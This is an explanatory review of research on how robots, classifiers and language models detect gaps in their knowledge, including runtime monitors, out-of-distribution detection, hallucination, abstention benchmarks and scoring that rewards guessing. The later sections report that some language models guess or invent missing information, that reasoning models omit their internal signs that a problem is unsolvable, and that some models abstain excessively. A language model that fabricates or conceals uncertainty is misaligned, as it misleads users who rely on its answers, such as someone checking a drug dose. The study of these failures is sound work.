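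The first versions of this method needed so much computation that robots moved slowly and dealt with at most two people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, which gives about 125 predictions a second for one person. In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, their robot made 11 predictions a second for five people and moved among them at an average of 0.7 metres a second.

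At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues therefore had to exclude fast movement from the predictions for anyone the camera showed standing still. They also observed near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. People often changed course in response to the robot, whereas Fisac's model assumes that they ignore it.

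### When the right objective is missing

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to robot arms that learn what people want. Each hypothesis $\theta$ is a set of weights on things the robot can measure: how efficiently it moves and how close a cup is to the table and to a laptop. Ordinary updating picks the best of these hypotheses even if the person cares about something else, just as the program with three diseases always diagnosed one of the three.

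Bobu and colleagues' robot updates a joint belief $b(\theta,\beta)$ instead. If some listed objective explains the person's behaviour, that objective gets a high $\beta$. If none does, the robot can stop and ask for clarification when

$$\arg\max_\beta\, b(\beta \mid \theta) < \beta_{\min} \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\beta_{\min}$ is a threshold chosen in advance. Low confidence under every objective suggests that the right one is not on the list.

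Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. When they tried to protect the laptop, the robot assigned high confidence to the right objective in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. It assigned low confidence to every objective when they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which it could not represent.

The method failed for some people when they started from a different position. They were still protecting their clothes, but their movements happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

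People can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. The robot then has to respond quickly, so it estimates $\beta$ from wasted effort:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table, so $\hat\beta$ is high. Turning the cup upright may change its height slightly, but inefficiently, so a robot whose only listed feature is height computes a low $\hat\beta$ and hardly changes its objective.

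In a study with another twelve people, this method brought the arm's movements significantly closer to the intended ones when the relevant feature was missing from the robot's list, but made no significant difference when the feature was on it. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to other parts of the task. They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task, which is understandable, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

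The robot cannot infer from a low $\beta$ which objective is missing, or even whether one is missing. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but under the robot's formula it was better to move it down to table height immediately. Their demonstrations therefore looked poor to the robot even though the objective was on its list, and it could identify the objective clearly only after combining all twelve demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong assumption about how people act.

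A high $\beta$ is not conclusive either, as the laptop case shows. A richer list of objectives makes this problem worse, because any single demonstration will probably fit one of them. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations to discover that no single objective explains them all.

### The metacognitive loop

A system can also detect problems without having a probability for every action. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis proposed what they called the metacognitive loop, in which a system notes a violated expectation, assesses the problem and guides a response.

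*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes a robot in a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The robot ran into a fence that its sensors could not detect and kept trying to drive forward until someone shut it down to save its motors. If it had expected its position to change when it drove forward, it would have detected the problem, even with no knowledge of fences. Anderson and colleagues argue that a system should mainly monitor its own performance, because the world contains too much to model and nobody knows in advance which changes will matter.

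A system can respond to a gap in its knowledge simply by asking a question. One program controls trains through conversation. When a user told it to send "the Metro" to Boston, it noticed that it did not know the word "Metro" and asked what it meant.

The experimenters tested the loop on a program that learns by trial and error in a grid of 64 squares. Two opposite corners gave rewards or penalties. After 10,000 moves, the experimenters changed these values without signalling the change to the program. They tried 22 different changes, running each 20 times, and measured the program's reward per move as a share of the best possible average.

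The ordinary program learned throughout and made 5% of its moves at random. The other versions responded after three violated expectations. The simplest checked only the size of each reward, while the rest also checked for long delays and falling average rewards.

| Response | Average score over the 10,000 moves after the change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning only | 0.530 |
| Start again, checking only the size of rewards | 0.545 |
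| Start again, using all the checks | 0.546 |
| Explore much more for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
| Explore much more, then gradually less | 0.526 |
| Judge how serious the change is, then start again or explore | 0.567 |

The best version scored 7% higher than ordinary learning. Starting again helped most after drastic changes, such as when a reward and a penalty swapped places. But when rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, the program threw away a plan that was still nearly right. With all the checks switched on, it sometimes went through three or four plans in a single run.

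The ranking also depends on how long the new conditions last. Exploring heavily for 2,000 moves gave the lowest score overall, but in the last 2,000 moves it scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for ordinary learning. A robot whose environment soon changes again would not get this later benefit.

The loop can miss a change for the better. If a corner that used to give a penalty starts giving a reward, the program may not find out for a long time, because it has learned to avoid that corner and so its performance shows no sign of the change.

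The loop improves performance only if the gains from responding to real changes exceed the losses from false alarms. Monitoring also uses computation, though the amount was negligible in the grid.

In related work, *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a learner that monitors its own stability, restricts learning when its trust in the learning process falls, and later restores that trust.

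### Games whose rules change without notice

The designers of the grid program knew what kind of change to expect, but DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tested agents on changes that their builders did not know about. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes the programme's subject as novelty that violates an agent's stated or unstated assumptions about the world. The programme sorted these changes by what they affected (objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals or events) and gave each type three levels of difficulty.

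An early SAIL-ON test used the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluator's results. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple opponents. The evaluator introduced a change in one game and kept it for the rest.

| Change | Detection rate | Games won | Games won by the best competing agent |
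|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| New attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| New attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| New representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

Detecting a change and coping with it were clearly different skills. The agent detected only 32% of hard changes of representation but won 82% of those games. It detected more of the hard changes of class but won only 29% of those games, little better than the 25% expected among four equal players. The best competitor detected 24% of the hard class changes, half the agent's rate, and still won more often. Some changes probably made little difference to good play, so an agent could miss them without harm. The results table gives no detection figures for unchanged trials, so it does not show how many false alarms came with these detection rates.

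HYDRA, another agent from this line of research, tries to work out what has changed. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023), Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues tested it on balancing a pole, a task in Minecraft and a version of Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds at pigs. Its model has separate elements for actions, sudden events such as collisions, and continuous processes such as falling. HYDRA also writes some of its background assumptions into every planning problem, such as that gravity is 9.8 and a pig has 10 health points. Because these assumptions are explicit, a program can change them.

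HYDRA makes a plan, carries it out and records what happens. A failed plan does not necessarily mean the model is wrong. For example, felling a tree in Minecraft produces a random number of logs, and the model assumes the best case. If there are too few logs, HYDRA plans again. Mohan and colleagues use the term novelty only for lasting changes in the world, not for its ordinary randomness.

HYDRA also checks whether events match the model's predictions. When its monitors signal a change, it searches for an edit to the model that would make the agent competent again, then plans with the repaired model.

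Suppose an agent launches a bird at 14 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. With gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared, the bird should travel 20 metres over level ground, but it lands after 16.3. The agent could explain this by raising gravity in its model to 12 or lowering the launch speed to 12.65. Both changes predict the same path at every launch angle. Only the timing distinguishes them, since the flight would last 1.65 seconds with stronger gravity and 1.83 with a slower launch.

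Either edit would therefore let HYDRA hit a stationary pig again, but if the platforms were moving, the wrong edit could make it miss. Success after a repair is good evidence that the new model works for the current task, but weaker evidence that the agent has understood the change.

The search also depends on what the designers put in the model. One change in the test environment is a storm that blows the birds off course. If no element of the model represents wind, changing gravity or launch speed can only approximate its effects, much as the power plant's model gave wet coal as the explanation for a clogged pipe. Mohan and colleagues therefore advise designers to model as many relevant aspects of the world as they can without making planning too slow.

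In Minecraft, HYDRA can also look for missing information. If it cannot make the required object with its usual methods, it explores other rooms, opens chests and tries to mine unfamiliar objects.

Mohan and colleagues found that HYDRA adapted to certain types of change after few interactions, and that people could read the edits it made. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports very quick adaptation to one class of changes. Each trial of HYDRA had at most one change, which came between episodes and lasted until the trial ended. Overlapping or temporary changes would make it much harder to identify the right edit. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) has the related goal of recognising an important change immediately and working out what it is from the few observations available.

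### Monitoring robots without an explicit model

HYDRA can edit its assumption about gravity because the assumption has its own line in the model. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such a network has no separate line for gravity to edit, so research in 2026 has concentrated on runtime monitors, which watch a robot as it works and warn when it is likely to fail. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose robot controllers as brittle despite rapid progress, so these robots still need monitors.

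*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one such monitor, Sentinel, in detail. Building it requires only a description of the task and recordings of successful runs. The first of its two checks is whether the controller's plans are consistent over time. A controller plans a short sequence of movements, carries out part of it and plans again, so successive plans should broadly agree where they overlap. Sentinel compares whole distributions of plans because a robot may have several good ways to pick up a cup, and switching between them need not indicate a problem.

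A robot can also be consistently wrong. The one that drove into the fence would have passed this check because it always planned to go forward. Sentinel's second check covers such cases by asking a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, whether the robot is making progress.

A monitor also has to warn in time. The monitor in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) scores everything the robot has seen and done so far, and lowering its alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. It limits computation by using probes, small programs that read the internal activity of the robot's neural network.

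Average warning time can mislead because it includes only the failures that a monitor detects. Suppose one monitor detects 50 of 100 failures, after 5 seconds on average. A second detects the same 50 just as quickly and the other 50 after 15 seconds. Its average is 10 seconds, so it looks slower even though it detects twice as many failures. A fair comparison also needs each monitor's detection and false-alarm rates.

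Liu and colleagues' monitor estimates the risk of an action before the robot carries it out, since even an immediate warning is too late if the robot has already knocked over a glass. One part of the monitor learns from successful and failed runs to recognise when a robot is in trouble. The other predicts the situation that the proposed action would lead to, so that the first part can assess it. Liu and colleagues found that this gave a good balance between accuracy and early warning, both in simulation and on real robots. But because the monitor learns from recorded failures, it may be less reliable for kinds of failure missing from the recordings. Sentinel avoids this dependence by learning only from successful runs, though it may then treat an unusual but harmless way of doing the task as a fault.

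## Neural networks and language models

A neural network's knowledge is stored in millions or billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Each weight contributes to many outputs, so an engineer cannot read a list of background assumptions off the weights or attach a rebuttal to a particular assumption. Checks for inadequate knowledge therefore have to use what the network computes, mainly the probabilities it assigns to its inputs or answers.

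A network that sorts photographs into ten classes has the same weakness as the diagnostic program that covered only three diseases. Its probabilities add up to one even for a photograph that belongs to none of the classes. In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested training a second network, called a *density model*, to estimate how probable each input is (its *likelihood*), and refusing to classify any input with a low likelihood. This proposal treats a low raw $P^a(e)$ as a warning, which seems more reasonable here than in diagnosis because all the images have the same number of values.

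### High likelihoods for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on standard collections of small images. They trained one density model on photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on pictures of clothing. They then gave each model new images of the same kind and images of a kind not in its training data.

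| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The figures are bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood, so both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. Each colour photograph has 3,072 values, so a difference of just over 1 bit per value adds up to a large gap of about 3,300 bits. A detector that rejected images with low likelihoods would have rejected the dogs and trucks and accepted the house numbers.

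The same thing happened with two other designs of density model. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, which suggests that chance differences in training were not the cause. A model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to animals and vehicles, so the effect occurred in only one direction.

A much simpler model behaves in the same way. Suppose a model describes each value in an image by a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If new images have the same mean but a variance of $s^2$, the average log likelihood per value is

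$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The score rises as the variance $s^2$ falls, so images whose values stay close to the average get higher scores than the training images. Images with a quarter of the training variance gain 0.54 bits per value, or about 1,660 bits over 3,072 values.

Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this result for one type of density model. The house numbers had roughly the same average colours as the animals and vehicles but varied less in all three colour channels, so the formula predicted a higher likelihood for them whatever the model's weights were. The formula also explains why the effect was one-sided. To test it further, the researchers made images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the likelihoods rose. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

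The weighted coin has the same property, since its most probable sequence of 100 tosses, all heads, hardly ever occurs. That sequence would have a surprise index of 100%, so the index would not flag it as surprising either.

A second paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is *typical*, meaning close to the likelihoods the model usually gives to familiar data. A likelihood far above the usual range then counts against an input as much as one far below it, as with the $Z$ scores for CHILD. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but it helps little when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar likelihoods.

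### A background model as the simple rival

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, when they tried to identify bacteria from short pieces of their DNA. By one estimate, 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet identified. A classifier that must choose among known bacteria would give many of these sequences the wrong name. MYCIN similarly had no way to name the cause of Legionnaires' disease.

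Ren and colleagues trained a density model on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihoods for the two groups largely overlapped. These likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of Gs and Cs in the DNA sequence, which is of little help in identifying the bacterium. In the pictures of clothing and digits, the number of empty background pixels had a similar influence.

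The remedy is to train a second density model that learns only these broad statistics. Ren and colleagues took the same training data and replaced a fraction of the letters or pixel values at random, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys much of the detailed pattern but keeps the general composition. If $p_\theta$ is the original model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the *background model*, the score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}.$$

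If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels, as in the following invented example of two 784-pixel pictures. The figures are the number of bits by which each group of pixels lowers the log likelihood.

| | Shirt | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty pixels, at 0.1 bits each in both models | 400 | 630 |
| Other pixels | 384 | 154 |
| Bits per other pixel, original model | 4 | 6 |
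| Bits per other pixel, background model | 5 | 6 |
| Total, original model | 1,576 | 987 |
| Total, background model | 1,960 | 987 |
| LLR | 384 | 0 |

The original model predicts the digit's strokes badly but still gives the digit a higher likelihood than the shirt, because so much of the digit's picture is empty. The ratio is higher for the shirt than for the digit.

Ren and colleagues measured success by the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

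| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Likelihood alone | Ratio to background model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The improvement on images is large. The result for bacteria is more relevant to practice but much weaker, since the method still ranks about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Bacteria that were genetically further from the known classes were easier to detect. A rival method, based on how far an input lies from the known classes in the classifier's internal representation, reached 94.2% on clothing and digits but only 52.5% on bacteria, so success on easily distinguished images does not reliably predict success on harder problems. Ren and colleagues also tried a form of the "something else" option by adding a class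 of randomly altered inputs to the classifier. This approach reached 87.7% on the images and 65.2% on the bacteria.

Ren's background model is a straw model in Laskey's sense. Laskey's score, $\log_2(P^s(e)/P^a(e))$, is the inverse of Ren's ratio, measured in bits. Nobody believes that bacteria have randomly altered DNA, but the altered version is useful for comparison because it lacks what distinguishes the known classes.

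Laskey's limit on false alarms is little help here, however. In the test with clothing, the ratios for unfamiliar images clustered around zero, while those for familiar images were mostly positive. An unfamiliar image therefore scores about 0 bits on Laskey's scale, where the limit on false alarms is 100%. It stands out because familiar images score well below zero on that scale, just as wet coal in the power plant raised the conflict without making it positive. The limit also assumes that the assessed model is exactly right about familiar cases, and a trained network only approximates them. A designer therefore has to set the threshold by testing it on data. Ren and colleagues also used other unfamiliar inputs, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, to choose the amount of random alteration, although they found that simulated inputs could be used instead.

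*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends an even simpler comparison as a safeguard, checking a density model's results against those of an ordinary multivariate normal distribution. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the original failure as particularly marked when the new data are "simpler" than the training data, which fits the results for greyed and uniform images. A low likelihood may therefore still reveal an unfamiliar image if it is complicated, but a plain one is more likely to be missed.

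### Token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This probability is the easiest signal to obtain, because the model computes it anyway.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, not to the claims they express. If a model asked for the capital of Australia would answer "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 35% and "The capital is Canberra" 20%, no single answer has a probability above 40%, although 95% of the answers agree. Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because the answer is one letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the larger models of the time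 were well calibrated on such questions in a suitable format, so answers with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time.

Later training can worsen calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of its 2023 model GPT-4. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred outputs.

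Good calibration does not prevent false answers either. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a *hallucination*. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model which predicts text well should produce some, even under ideal conditions. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know". For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, it shows that

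$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \text{small corrections},$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If $s$ is 20%, the model has a billion training examples and its calibration is perfect, the corrections for birthdays come to about one percentage point, so the model gives a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others never appear, and a model cannot know them. But people who write about a birthday usually state a date, so a model that imitates them faithfully also states one, even when it does not know the birthday.

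The proof concerns models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else. But it would imitate human text poorly.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The second signal comes from asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. Another program can group answers with the same meaning, so that differences in wording are not counted as disagreement. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model lacking the knowledge to answer produces something arbitrary, so its answers are likely to contradict one another.

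For example, the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author of the 2025 paper, and told to give a date only if it knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which are all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Any one of these answers would have looked confident, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

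Comparing a model's answers does not reveal a mistake that it makes every time. A popular misconception in the training text may appear in all ten answers. A faulty method can have a similar effect. The same model answered either 2 or 3 in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, so taking the most common answer would not have helped. Answers from the same weights are not independent, much like the readings of our machine's two sensors when a short circuit forced both to read 1.

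A model's repeated answers can also disagree when it knows the answer. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4%. Even a model that answers correctly in 99% of independent attempts will make at least one mistake in ten attempts about 10% of the time. A single odd answer is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, and a reliable estimate takes many repetitions, each using as much computation as the original answer.

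### Estimates of what the model knows

A model can also estimate directly whether it is right. Kadavath and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in 2022. In the first, the model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". The estimates improved when the model could look at several of its own answers before judging one. In the second, the researchers trained the model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without considering any particular answer.

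P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint to a mathematical problem. The predictions also carried over partly to kinds of task absent from the training, but the model struggled to give well-calibrated figures for them. This weakness matters because a system most needs a warning on new tasks. For example, a predictor trained on which geography questions a model gets wrong may be unreliable on legal questions.

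The estimate need not appear in the model's text. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier research found signs of accuracy and uncertainty in the model's internal activity, so a separate program may be able to read them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examined *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. When a problem had no solution, the models' internal activity showed signs of this, but the models often left this out of their answers.

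### Questions with false or missing premises

A model may not know Kalai's birthday. Other questions have no right answer as they stand. "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she won two. Another question asks how much prednisone to give a dog who is prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but does not include her weight. The answer would be 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 for a 30-kilogram dog.

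The three cases also call for different responses. A model should admit that it does not know the birthday, correct the premise about Curie, and ask for the dog's weight. The three signals are less suited to the last two cases. A model that always assumes a 10-kilogram dog will answer "50 milligrams" consistently and with a high probability, and its arithmetic will be correct, but its confidence depends on the assumed weight.

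The dog comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, the broadest test of this ability. They searched 82 existing collections of questions, kept those that suited their purpose and added others of their own, for a total of 20. The test has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to catch models that decline too often. It covers six situations:

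- nobody knows the answer
- the question has a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background information is incomplete
- the user's intention is unclear

The researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, so a word problem might become "How many apples does she have left?" A response counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", pointed out what was missing, or gave a partial answer with a caveat. Another language model judged whether each response met this definition, and it agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. The main measure was *recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

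The results for 20 models varied widely. Some were close to perfect on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, and close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing information. Size made almost no difference. Versions of the Llama model with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights had nearly the same average score. Accuracy and abstention did not reliably improve together. They did on mathematical problems with missing information, but on questions about recent events the more accurate models abstained less.

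Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, which isolates the effect of that training fairly well. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had concentrated on. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Raising the reasoning limit of one of these models from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

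The likely reason is that this kind of training uses problems whose answers a program can check, so it rewards the model for a definite correct answer but never for noticing that there isn't one. Tülu 3, a set of models released at successive stages of training, supports this explanation. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, though not when background information was incomplete, while the final stage of reinforcement learning reduced it.

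Reasoning does help with some errors. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling the word out letter by letter. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in models' written reasoning than in their final answers, but counting those doubts as abstention produced more false alarms. One model had learned to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length even when the question was sound.

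An instruction describing the situations in which the model should not answer made it abstain more often, without many more false alarms. But as with a list of rebuttals, somebody has to think of the situations first. The models in the test date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The test also uses single questions, so its scores don't predict whether an agent on a long task would look up the dog's weight or invent one and order the drug.

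### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, reward it. These tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better however small $p$ is.

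"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth allowed partial credit, but its grading scale might still rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in every question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

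$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. This is Chow's reject rule turned into an exam instruction. Some exams for people already deduct points, including several in India, and the American SAT used to do so.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model abstains when unsure. The other always guesses, so on average it gets 68 answers right and 32 wrong.

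| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −220 |

Stating the threshold matters because no single policy is best for every threshold. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer in the second row and abstain in the third. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to include the thresholds, because they think separate hallucination tests will have little influence as long as the benchmarks on which a model's reputation depends still favour guessing.

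The mathematics is beyond dispute, but whether these scores are the main reason that models guess is an empirical question. *KGHaluBench* (2026) provides evidence on both sides. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave correct descriptions in 38.8% of cases. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Since the two models seem to know about the same amount, the difference must come largely from how their developers trained them to handle doubt, as one would expect from the argument.

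Three other models, however, declined to answer about half the questions: GPT-oss-20B (55.9%), GPT-5-Mini (49.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49.4%). Their developers had evidently not made them guess every time to raise benchmark scores. These models abstained so often that *KGHaluBench* warns against excessive abstention, and suggests that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find the answer.

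Another reply is that benchmarks are only part of the problem. During training, a separate network called a reward model often scores the language model's answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward model favours long and confident answers, the language model will learn to produce detailed fabrications. Fair benchmarks would reveal these fabrications but would not stop the training from causing them.

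*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to the kind of reinforcement learning that had reduced abstention in Tülu 3. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The harm Kirichenko and colleagues found is therefore probably not inherent in training for reasoning. *I-CALM* (2026) also builds on Kalai's argument, but encourages abstention without retraining the model.

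Neither kind of incentive is enough if the model misjudges its chances of being right. With a threshold of 75%, a model should abstain when its confidence is 60%, but it will still answer if it is 95% confident of the dog's dose because it has assumed a weight. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") don't distinguish a biography with one wrong date from one that is invented throughout, and leave out useful responses such as asking a question. They also note that access to a search engine reduces hallucinations, but the old scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

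### Wrong answers in current models

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cite Kalai's argument as a reason for their index, which covers factual questions from many fields. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers the score, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

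According to Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index in autumn 2026, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%. Earlier in the year, the company had reported a best figure of 56%, so the models' factual knowledge was growing quickly.

These figures imply that Fable 5.1, with 68% right and an index of 46, answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, leaving about 10% for abstentions and partly correct answers. It gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right. Carbon led the index because it made fewer errors. It was not among the top three for accuracy, so it had at most 66% right and therefore at most about 12% wrong.

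Which of the two is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon scores higher, whatever its exact accuracy was, once a wrong answer loses about two-thirds of the point that a right answer earns. For someone checking a drug dose, a wrong answer is far more harmful than that penalty implies.
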